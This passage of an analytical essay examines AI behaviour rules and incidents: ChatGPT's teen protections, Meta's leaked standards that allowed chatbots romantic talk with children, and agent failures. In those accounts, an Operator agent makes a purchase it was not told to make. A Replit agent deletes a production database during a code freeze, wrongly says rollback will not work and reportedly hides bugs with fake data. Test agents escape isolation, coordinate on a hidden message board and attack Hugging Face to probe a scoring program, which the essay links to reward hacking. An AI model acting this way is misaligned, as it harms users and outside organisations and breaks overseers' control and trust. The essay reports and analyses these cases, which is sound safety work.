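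That is expensive but not absurd for a company of OpenAI's size, and it wouldn't need to review everyone. A reviewer could start with accounts that had hundreds of flags over several months, which are presumably much rarer than accounts with one. The reviewer could also do something milder than calling the police, such as contacting a parent if the company already had their details, though in April 2025 it usually didn't.

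### New rules and controls for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, change some settings, and receive notifications in a limited number of high-risk situations. These notifications are the most direct answer to the problem of unanswered flags, because they send some of the flags to someone who can check on the teenager in person.

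The controls depend on the teenager's cooperation. In October 2025 a *Washington Post* columnist got round them within minutes by logging out and making a new account, and a teenager who is hiding his distress from his parents has an obvious motive to do the same. The controls may still benefit a teenager who stays linked, so the Raines' side goes too far in citing this test as proof that the controls are ineffective.

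OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to the Model Spec on 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

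OpenAI was more specific in the release notes, where it wrote that with teenagers the model should refuse to take part in immersive roleplay involving self-harm, sex or violence, or to help conceal harm. When there is a credible risk, it should intervene early and encourage the user to involve a parent or another trusted adult. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the ban on first-person romantic and sexual roleplay holds even if the prompt is fictional, historical or educational.

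These rules address several of the weaknesses above. The model no longer has to wait for danger to be imminent, a fictional framing excuses less, and secrecy is a reason for concern. OpenAI chose stronger guardrails and referrals to offline help instead of the Raines' proposal to end conversations automatically. A frightened teenager can therefore still benefit from the model continuing the conversation, but every reply has to be right.

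The under-18 principles work only if ChatGPT identifies teenage users. When OpenAI announced the principles, it was in the early stages of rolling out a model that predicts a user's age. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 rules and lets adults verify their age. That default mostly inconveniences adults, which seems right because mistaking a teenager for an adult is worse than the reverse. But it doesn't protect a teenager whom the model confidently classifies as an adult. OpenAI describes age prediction and parental controls as product-level safeguards, separate from the Spec, so a fault in either can prevent good rules from being applied even when the Spec hasn't changed.

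In August 2026 OpenAI turned these measures into a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The company automatically places users in this version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give their age as 13 to 17. The accompanying revision of the Spec goes beyond roleplay. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, do anything to make them emotionally dependent, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Parents can also receive notifications related to eating disorders.

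A teenager who believes that a chatbot loves him may trust it more than his mother, so the August rule may reduce suicide risk even though it concerns relationships. The rule is also easier to check than most rules about dependence, because an evaluator can usually spot a claim to have feelings in a single reply.

The evidence on whether ChatGPT now handles such conversations better comes largely from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company tested long conversations, where it had admitted a weakness in August. The score of over 95% is encouraging, although OpenAI wrote the test and one failure in twenty would still be serious. In 2026 it also added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. These evaluations measure how a model answers when the teenage standards apply, but not whether the age predictor finds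 the right users, whether an alert reaches a parent in time, or whether fewer teenagers come to harm.

In November 2025, Character.AI took the blunter step of barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. For teenagers whose age the company identifies correctly, this removes the risk of a bad reply late in a long conversation, but also any comfort the characters gave.

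California now requires some of these measures. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and they must publish it on their websites. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator.

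The law would have helped Adam less than one might hope. ChatGPT already referred him to crisis services, more than 100 times by OpenAI's count. The law's extra duties towards minors begin only when the operator knows the user's age, so an operator can avoid some of these duties by never asking, although a court may not be sympathetic.

From July 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. If a company's count doubles, the state can't tell from that alone whether the company improved its detector, gained users or made its users more distressed.

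## Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, considered whether a chatbot may talk romantically with a child and wrote rules allowing it. This differs from the problem at OpenAI, whose rules on flattery, delusions, dependence and self-harm were missing, too narrow or untested when people came to harm.

The public learned of these rules on 14 August 2025 from Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), an investigation by Jeff Horwitz. He had seen an internal document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", and Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

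### What the standards allowed

The document was more than 200 pages long and covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the chatbots on its three platforms. Staff and contractors used it to decide which behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained these products. It served much the same purpose as OpenAI's Model Spec, but Meta kept it confidential. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

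Under these standards, a chatbot could have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. It could also tell children that they were attractive, and one approved example involved an eight-year-old. The standards did prohibit a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also prohibited it from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to the article *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

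Meta doesn't allow children under 13 on its platforms, but some get in with a false date of birth, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) notes. The drafters included an eight-year-old, which showed that they expected chatbots to meet such children anyway. The limit on sexual description, as Horwitz quotes it, mentions only children under 13, so it is unclear what a chatbot could say about a 14-year-old.

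After Horwitz sent Meta questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations and called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies banned sexualised roleplay between adults and minors and content that sexualises children, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to release the new version. Five days later, senators complained in a letter that it was unclear what the revisions entailed (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025).

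Stone's explanation may be partly right. Busy approvers can miss a bad example in a document this long, and the chief ethicist may have approved it without reading that page. But the limits are hard to explain as an oversight, because someone who allows romance and forbids descriptions of sexual acts has presumably compared the two. Perhaps the drafters started from Meta's ban on sexualising children, tried to work out what it still allowed, and concluded that romance without explicit sex complied.

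### Why another clause would not have helped

Writing a missing clause, widening a narrow one or testing an untested one does not fix a clause that permits harmful behavior. By Stone's account, Meta already had a general ban that conflicted with the permission, and a second ban would have conflicted with it too. More testing could have made things worse, because a chatbot that flirted with children could have passed tests based on the standards.

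A rule that permits harmful replies can also do more damage than having no rule. Suppose a contractor has to judge two replies to a 12-year-old who says he is in love with the chatbot. The chatbot kindly turns him down in one and says it loves him too in the other. Without a rule, the contractor would use her own judgement and probably reject the second reply, but Meta's standards would require her to mark both as acceptable.

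Meta had a partial defence, because the document stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and nobody had told the chatbots to seek romance with children. But if contractors can only label replies acceptable or unacceptable, a gentle refusal and a declaration of love get the same label, so the labels don't train the model to prefer the refusal. Other training signals, such as users' approval, could then push it towards the declaration of love, much as they pushed GPT-4o towards flattery. Meta has not explained publicly how it used the labels, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

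The permission probably doesn't explain everything Meta's chatbots did. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that they flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. The written rules allowed flirting, but even before August they did not allow chatbots to describe sexual acts to a child in roleplay. Meta therefore also had an enforcement problem, which it could not solve by deleting a few passages from the rules.

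### Linking each permission to its hazards

Meta still needed to write permissions. Without them, a cautious contractor might reject useful chatbot responses, such as advice to a 15-year-old who is nervous about a first date or help with a love poem for an English class.

Meta could instead have required a record for every permission that involves children. A permission can escape a traceability check that starts from hazards, because it may not address any, so the record has to start from the clause and ask which hazards it creates. For romantic talk with children, it might have looked like this:

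- **Who might receive these replies:** any child with an account, including those under 13 who gave a false age, and lonely children who use the chatbot every day.
- **Hazards:** the child treats the chatbot as a partner; the child comes to see romantic attention from an adult-sounding stranger as normal.
- **Possible losses:** withdrawal from friends and family; sexual exploitation by an adult who approaches the child in the same way.
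- **Existing controls:** bans on describing sexual acts in roleplay and on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.
- **Benefit to the child:** none that requires romance.

Both controls restrict explicit language, but neither prevents the hazards. An approver would have had to find better controls, accept the hazards in writing or delete the permission. Deletion seems most likely, because the permission offered so little benefit compared with the danger. Helping with the love poem would easily pass the same check, because the chatbot can do it without pretending to be anyone's partner.

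Meta also had outside warnings. Senator Edward Markey had written to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about AI chatbots in September 2023. Common Dreams reported that the children's advocacy group ParentsTogether Action issued an advisory on the possible harms of Meta's chatbot four months before the Reuters investigation. After the investigation, an advocate told Common Dreams that the policy was designed to "normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". A reviewer could have identified normalisation as a hazard without knowing Meta's intentions, which are hard to establish from outside.

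With a record, the approvers would have been approving a specific claim about children, which is harder to overlook than one example in 200 pages. That would not have guaranteed a better decision, because they could have written "low risk" and signed, and Meta's chief ethicist had already signed off on the rules once.

### How such a document can pass review

Horwitz quotes several other rules that depend on visible features of a chatbot's output. For each rule, the last column of this table gives a question that a reviewer could not answer from the output alone.

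| Subject | What made an output acceptable | What a reviewer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Romance with a child | No description of sexual acts in roleplay | What does the child believe after weeks of this? |
| False story about a living person | A statement that the story is untrue | Will the user delete the statement before sharing it? |
| Legal, medical or financial advice | No definitive wording such as "I recommend" | Will the user act on the advice anyway? |
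| Picture of someone hurting an old man | No death or gore | Does the user want to threaten somebody with it? |

Rules like Meta's are easy to apply, since two contractors would usually agree on whether a reply describes a sexual act or a picture shows gore. They meet OpenAI's drafting standard fairly well, which is that readers should be able to recognise a clear violation. That standard helps identify vague rules, but a clear rule can meet it and still permit something it should prohibit.

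Meta's drafters considered the user's age, but apparently only to decide how explicit a reply could be. They don't seem to have asked how a child would understand it. An eight-year-old may think that someone loves him when the chatbot is only playing a part, which an adult who requests a love scene generally knows.

Reviewers who judge one reply at a time also miss the effect of repetition, as they do with emotional dependence in adults. They might find a single affectionate message just silly, but a child who gets similar messages every night may start to keep them secret from his parents.

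The format resembles social media moderation, where a platform decides which posts are bad enough to remove. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content differs from producing it. A platform may have good reason to leave up an unpleasant post, because removing it silences the author. That reason is much weaker when the company's own chatbot writes the message, so a standard that suits moderation may be far too permissive for a chatbot.

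By keeping its rules secret, Meta lost another chance to catch the mistake. When OpenAI published its flat-Earth example in 2024, a critic objected at once, and Meta's permission for romantic talk with children would surely have drawn a stronger reaction. In a blog post also titled *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, Willison called such documents some of the best available guides to how these systems can be expected to behave. He wanted AI companies to be more open about them, though he found it understandable that Meta had kept this one confidential.

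### The Senate inquiry and changes for teenagers

The day after the investigation appeared, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through the Senate subcommittee he chairs. The inquiry would examine whether Meta's AI products enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harms to children, and whether the company had misled the public, according to *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Hawley also ordered Meta to preserve its records. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he objected that the company had retracted the rules only after they came to light.

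Senator Edward J. Markey made a similar complaint in a letter, writing that Meta did not revise the rules until Reuters made them public. Meta says it acted slightly earlier, when Reuters sent its questions, but even by that account a journalist prompted the change.

In September Hawley widened the inquiry to other companies, including OpenAI. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) said that Zuckerberg had declined an invitation to testify and that Meta's reply to the first demand was due on 19 September. These announcements contain Hawley's demands and accusations, not findings.

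Meta responded to the criticism with new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps worldwide. Meta said it was developing an updated version for them, but Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) noted that the suspension coincided with the start of a child safety trial in New Mexico. In April the company announced that parents would be able to see what their children discuss with its AI.

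Suspending teenagers' access to the characters is a stronger safeguard than rewording a rule, because they can't have a romance with a character they can't reach. But the suspension covered only the characters, while the 2025 standards had also applied to the general assistant. Parental oversight may help with the assistant, if parents read the summary they are given and it reveals a romance.

### Court cases and Meta's position

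Meta also lost or settled several large cases about children in 2026, but the main ones concerned its social media platforms and did not decide whether its chatbot rules were lawful. Thubron's *Meta settles a lawsuit that said it addicted students* reports that in March a New Mexico jury found the company liable for misleading the public about safety and exposing children to harm, with penalties of $375 million. The state had argued in part that Meta's recommendation algorithms made it easier for adults to contact teenagers. The privacy group EPIC reported a further judgment of nearly $1 billion in a related New Mexico case in August.

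On 26 August Meta settled with four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states had alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and hid the risks to children. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, puts the cost at more than $17 billion over ten years, or less than $13 billion if Google and TikTok don't adopt some of the same measures. Meta agreed to a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, a night-time block and better age checks, among other changes, and must give an independent auditor broad access to its information. An auditor with similar access to the chatbot standards could have found that they permitted romantic talk with children before a journalist did.

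Meta denied the states' allegations. Its chief legal officer called the settlement groundbreaking but said its success depended on other platforms following Meta's lead. In October, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), the company settled with two teenagers who said social media had harmed them, and said it would continue to defend itself in court. It also planned to appeal a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico over data privacy and hate speech.

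State attorneys general may pursue chatbot developers next. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern", and Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected pressure on developers to grow. According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications in the social media case. In a case about chatbots, lawyers could start with a document in which Meta's staff had approved the conduct. This gives companies a reason to review carefully what they permit their chatbots to do, but also to write less down. A record of the hazards that each permission creates could also become evidence, so companies may be reluctant to keep one unless a regulator requires it.

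## Agents that deleted data, spent money or entered other organisations' systems

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as through what it writes, and a deleted file or a completed payment is harder to undo than a written reply. In 2025 an OpenAI agent bought groceries that its user had not ordered, and an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. In 2026 agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations.

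OpenAI wrote its rules on side effects after the first two incidents and before the later ones, so their timing gives some idea of what the rules achieved.

### An unrequested purchase

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a preview for subscribers paying $200 a month. It uses a web browser by processing images of the screen and moving a cursor. A *Washington Post* journalist, whose account the NZ Herald republished, asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave an address. The journalist also logged in to some grocery delivery services, forgetting that those services had saved credit cards.

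Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. The journalist said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to the delivery service Instacart. A few minutes later, a notification of a purchase appeared on the journalist's phone. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator then gave the total as $19.68. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page lists the purchase as incident 1028, dated 7 February 2025.

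OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company promised to tighten confirmation requirements and better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

OpenAI had foreseen this hazard. Its *Operator System Card* (2025), published two weeks before the incident, warned that the model "may inadvertently buy the wrong product". OpenAI had sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. It then required the model to ask for confirmation before risky actions, such as purchases, and to refuse some tasks, such as trading shares. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes a leaked copy of the prompt, in which OpenAI told the model to ask before the last step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases and deletions, but not before adding something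 to a cart. This rule covered the incident almost exactly, because the journalist had allowed Operator to add items to the cart but not to check out.

OpenAI had also tested for the hazard by giving the model, without safeguards, 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong person, a medication reminder set for the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model with safeguards asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it.

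These figures allow a rough estimate of the remaining risk. If five tasks in 100 go seriously wrong and the model fails to ask in 8% of cases, then

0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004

or four serious, unconfirmed mistakes per thousand tasks. At a million tasks, that is about 4,000. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate assumes that a model that has made a mistake is no more likely to skip the question. A model that has mistaken a price search for an order may also treat the order as already approved. The estimate also assumes that users read the confirmation and spot the error.

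OpenAI fairly thought that 92% significantly reduced the risk, and it limited the first release to a small group to watch for problems. But the card does not state a score below which OpenAI would have held Operator back. The company had found the hazard, written a rule and tested it, and then released a product that it knew would sometimes break the rule. That was probably reasonable for $31 eggs, but it becomes less reasonable as agents get access to more valuable things.

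### A deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a description in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, was testing it in what NDTV described as a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted his production database, the live database the software depended on.

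Accounts of the loss differ. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", refers to permanent data loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, after the agent had told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) would not work. Fortune's account is more specific, so the lasting loss was probably much smaller than it first appeared.

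The false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion, because a less persistent user might have given up on recovering the data. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made the statement up or not known what recovery options existed. The Stack, which was more sceptical of his complaints, quoted documentation describing a rollback that also reverses database changes. That passage concerns the development environment, where programmers try things out, so the agent's answer might have been a bad guess about the live system. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and reports, which would be harder to explain as a guess.

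Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's own account of its behaviour. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity of the disaster at 95 out of 100. These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, and panic is plausible because people who delete databases often say they panicked. The agent's logs would be much more informative.

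Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He acknowledged the complaint about the code freeze, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode that would let users discuss changes without risking live code.

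These fixes hardly depend on the model's behaviour. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. If the agent can't reach the live database, it can misread its instructions without destroying anything there. But the user will eventually want finished changes in the live system, and somebody will then have to give the agent access or make the changes by hand.

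A special clause about side effects could have added little here. Replit built its agent around a language model, so both the model developer's rules and Replit's own instructions could have been relevant. But the user had explicitly forbidden the deletion, so any specification that tells a model to follow its user's legitimate instructions covers the case.

### What OpenAI's rules said about actions

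The May 2024 draft of the Model Spec was still in force when Operator bought the eggs. OpenAI published the next edition five days later, on 12 February 2025. Its overview warned that an assistant might misunderstand "clean up my desktop" and delete all the files. This is a good example of a side effect, but the overview listed it among general risks. The remedies were to follow the chain of command, consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate.

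The February section on the chain of command, where OpenAI later put its rules for agents, had no clause on side effects. It did ban overstepping, at the highest authority level. For example, the model could suggest how a user might approach a difficult colleague, but must never message the colleague itself. A careful reader could have applied this ban to an unrequested purchase, but the section did not mention backups, costs or irreversible actions.

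By October 2025 OpenAI had added side effects and irreversible actions to several parts of its specification. The list of ways to reduce errors now began with controlling side effects, and the definition of a tool included a warning that some actions are difficult or impossible to reverse. When a user's goals were unclear, an agent now had to minimise the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause. OpenAI had also tightened the ban on overstepping instructions. In February the model could pursue goals in ways that its instructions stated or "implied", but by October the instructions had to state or "logically" dictate those ways.

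OpenAI added new rules for agents to its Model Spec on 12 September 2025, according to its release notes. The two main clauses are "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" and "Control and communicate side effects". Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) for a product that combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code and access to services such as Google Drive. The card described safeguards that expanded on Operator's, so OpenAI had already dealt with the concern at product level before adding the clauses to the Spec.

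### Scope, irreversibility, proportion and surprise

The first clause requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of what the agent may do. This scope must specify which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data), and when the agent must stop and ask. The agent must stay within it even if going further seems to be in the user's interest.

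A product can set the scope in advance, as when a user of a coding tool selects an option to apply changes automatically. If the product doesn't, the agent can propose a scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to book everything. Before booking, the agent lists the flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks if this is right.

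OpenAI compares this with the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which a program gets only the access it needs. But it warns against a scope so narrow that the agent asks about every trivial step, since people who receive too many requests get used to approving them all. This warning applies to Operator, whose confirmations protect users only if they think before approving.

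Every scope must also include a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. The agent may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or start other agents unless the instructions explicitly authorise it. If an agent delegates work, the agents under it must keep to the same scope and obey any later order to stop.

The second clause applies within the agreed scope. An agent must keep side effects to a minimum, especially irreversible ones, and each action must be proportionate to the task. It must also avoid bad surprises, which OpenAI defines as unexpected, lasting and negative outcomes that the user might not have meant to allow. All three criteria count against both of the 2025 incidents:

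| Criterion | Egg purchase | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | The user would have had to cancel the order or ask for a refund | The user had to recover the data by hand |
| Proportion | Comparing prices does not require buying anything | A freeze does not require any change |
| Surprise | The user found out from a card alert | The user had forbidden changes |

The clause is more useful when the agent has permission to act but could do so in several ways. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The good agent offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, while the bad agent immediately does what the user asked. OpenAI also recommends making backups, doing a trial run and recording each action and how to reverse it. It prefers actions the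 agent can reverse itself to those the user would have to reverse.

Some of these requirements are much easier to test than others. An evaluator can check whether an agent made a backup or spent more than $4,000, but two evaluators might disagree about whether deleting a large log file was proportionate. In its account of its approach, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world. These aims can conflict, because an agent must fill in some details to be useful but may make unwanted purchases if it fills in too many.

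OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a form that software can read, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. This may be the most valuable idea in either clause, because the platform could then enforce part of the scope itself. If the journalist's request had produced a record with a maximum cost of zero, a payment system that checked the record could have blocked the purchase, however Operator had understood the request. A list of permitted tools might have protected Lemkin's database, though a cost limit would not have.

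### Outside systems in 2026

The incidents of 2026 were more serious because the victims had not asked an agent to do anything. OpenAI agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA's report on the October revision of the Model Spec cited the attack as an example of a model breaking rules while pursuing an assigned goal.

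The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that agents in its own test had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers.

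On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during incorrectly set up evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One of the models had published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

All these breaches happened while developers, not customers, were running the models. Most safety checks for chatbots apply at release, which makes sense because a delusional reply in a laboratory harms nobody. But an agent with internet access can do damage months before its developer decides whether to release it. A release test cannot protect outsiders from this, because running the test may itself be dangerous.

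### Text, training or containment

OpenAI's Model Spec had clauses that covered the attack on Hugging Face. Since the autumn of 2025 it had forbidden hacking without explicit authorisation and required agents to stay in scope, and these rules also applied to any agents working under them. The "No other objectives" clause barred the model from pursuing its own goals, including accumulating data or credentials. OpenAI had also already told the model to act as though its side effects were real, even if it was probably in a simulation or a test.

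OpenAI's Spec had a weak point in tests of hacking ability. Such a test has to authorise some hacking, so the general ban no longer settles what the agent may do, and compliance depends on whether the agent can tell where the permitted target ends. The rule about simulations also has an exception for cases in which someone explicitly instructs the model otherwise. A misconfigured evaluation could connect an agent to the internet after testers have told it that every machine it can reach is part of an exercise. If the agent then attacked a real company, it would arguably have followed the Spec. The Spec does not apply to Anthropic's models, which answer to Anthropic's constitution.

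Still, the wording of the clauses on scope can't explain much of the Hugging Face incident, because it is very hard to read them as permission for hundreds of agents to attack another company to learn about a scoring program.

Training is a more likely cause of the attack. OpenAI's released models do not fully follow the Spec, and a model under test may follow it even less. METR's conclusion about the scoring program also fits a familiar problem with reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for high scores may learn to look for anything that raises a score, including information about how the scoring works. GPT-4o's flattery had a similar cause. METR's finding makes it plausible, but does not prove, that training caused the attack in this way.

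OpenAI's method for checking adherence to the Spec would probably not have revealed the problem either. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI has another model, GPT-5 Thinking, use the Spec and a marking guide to score a model's response to a prepared conversation. GPT-5 Thinking scores the response from 1 to 7 five times, and OpenAI converts the median into a pass or a fail. This can show whether an agent asks before deleting emails, but it is much less suited to showing what 1,200 agents will do over three days if they find a way to talk to each other.

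Containment failed most clearly. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, and they were neither. The number of agents makes this failure particularly important. Suppose that each agent has only one chance in 1,000 of attempting an attack during the test, independently of the others. With 1,200 agents, the probability that at least one attempts it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

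For this to fall to 1%, the chance for each agent would have to be about one in 120,000. No published test of a language model's adherence to a specification comes close to demonstrating a rate that low. The agents were also not independent. Once they shared a message board, one agent's discovery could reach the rest, which may be why more than half of them took part.

A developer therefore can't rely on a clause in the specification, even if it trains the models well to follow it, to keep a large group of capable agents inside a test. It needs barriers that hold when agents try to get out, and monitoring that quickly detects escapes. Replit also needed a barrier, and its main remedy was to separate the databases. OpenAI had to rely more on Operator asking first, because a shopping agent needs access to shops, although it could have used software outside the model to require the user's approval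 before payment.

Containment also has limits, because agents need access to email, files and websites to be useful. A customer who wants an agent to book a trip, for example, has to let it use outside websites. The more access people give agents, the more safety depends on training and on the rules that guide that training.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI revised these rules on 29 October 2026, in the edition that reorganised the Spec around five values. In the new text, as thezvi quotes it, the instruction to treat side effects as real remains at root level and applies even when a task is described as, or shows signs of being, a simulation, training run or evaluation. An explicit instruction can still lift it.

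This rule protects outsiders in case the agent is wrong. If an agent is right 95% of the time when it concludes that a server is fake, one in twenty of the servers it treats as fake is real. The rule also makes tests more informative, because developers can't learn how an agent behaves when its actions matter if it behaves differently whenever it detects a test. thezvi found it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since an action's direct effects presumably count as real too.

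A new passage forbids the model from getting round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. The older clause already required an agent to pass its scope on to the agents under it. The new passage also covers an agent that leaves a forbidden step to a program or another agent over which it has no formal authority. It fits the message board case better than the older clause did, because an agent that posts useful information for others to exploit is acting indirectly, even though it has not delegated anything in the usual sense.

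OpenAI also added a section on human oversight, which requires the model to support attempts to correct it or shut it down, make its actions easy to follow, and report signs that oversight has been compromised. Under this section, an agent that came across an unsanctioned message board during a test should stay away from it and tell somebody about it.

Another change concerns instructions that users give to restrain themselves. In thezvi's example, a user tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check with him, and order the cake only if he makes clear that he is overriding his earlier instruction. Likewise, if a programmer declares a code freeze and later asks the agent to fix a bug, the agent should not assume that the freeze is over. thezvi would go further and let users set restrictions that take real effort to lift. That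 seems wise for a production database, although a lock outside the model would protect it better.

The most disputed change moved "Control and communicate side effects" from root to user level, which lets both users and developers explicitly override the clause. Thezvi regretted this move and also disliked a related change to OpenAI's description of root rules, which now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command.

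According to Infobae, the changelog lists clearer guidance in the clause on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. It does not give a reason for the lower level. OpenAI's broader explanation for the revision is that a model should be faithful to what people intend, within the limits OpenAI sets, which suggests an argument for the lower level. Users are entitled to have their own files deleted without a backup, and an agent that insists on making one wastes their time. The older text already let users decide which side effects were acceptable when they agreed the scope, so on this view the new level mostly describes a power they had before.

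That argument works for side effects that fall on the person giving the instruction, but less well for those that fall on anyone else. Under the October 2025 clause, agents were supposed to favour approaches that are minimally disruptive to "non-users" as well as users, and Hugging Face was a non-user. A customer can accept a risk to his own database, but not on behalf of an unrelated company. Other hard rules still give outsiders some protection, since the model must not break the law whatever a user tells it, but plenty of disruption is legal. For example, an agent could probably send a small charity 4,000 polite enquiries in an afternoon without committing a crime.

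Developers can also override the clause, because it has only user-level authority. A company that sells a coding agent has a commercial reason to make it fast, and confirmations and backups slow it down. The company can instruct the model to skip them by default, and customers may not know. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by splitting the clause. Users could then waive precautions that protect only their own money and data, while the duty to limit harm to other people would stay at root level.

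## Why specifications centred on misuse overlooked harm to the user

A user soon notices and complains when an agent deletes a database, but one whose chatbot flatters him, agrees with his delusion or keeps him company every night may see nothing to complain about for months. OpenAI had prepared far more thoroughly for people who wanted to use its models to harm others than for users whom the models might harm by pleasing them.

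The best evidence comes from OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that its blocking evaluations were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", and acknowledged that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked. It tested frontier models extensively for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons before launch. But it relied partly on real use to reveal subtler problems, such as changes in tone, so customers may be the first to discover that a model is flattering them.

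This is one company's explanation of one failure, so it doesn't show how other developers divided their tests. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models follow their specifications, reports that OpenAI disclosed little more about its behaviour evaluations. Outsiders therefore can't count how many of those evaluations concerned misuse.

### Three categories of risk

The Model Spec shows a similar emphasis. In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI sorted risks into three broad categories:

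- **Misaligned goals:** the model pursues the wrong objective because it misunderstands the task or a third party misleads it, for example through instructions hidden in a web page.
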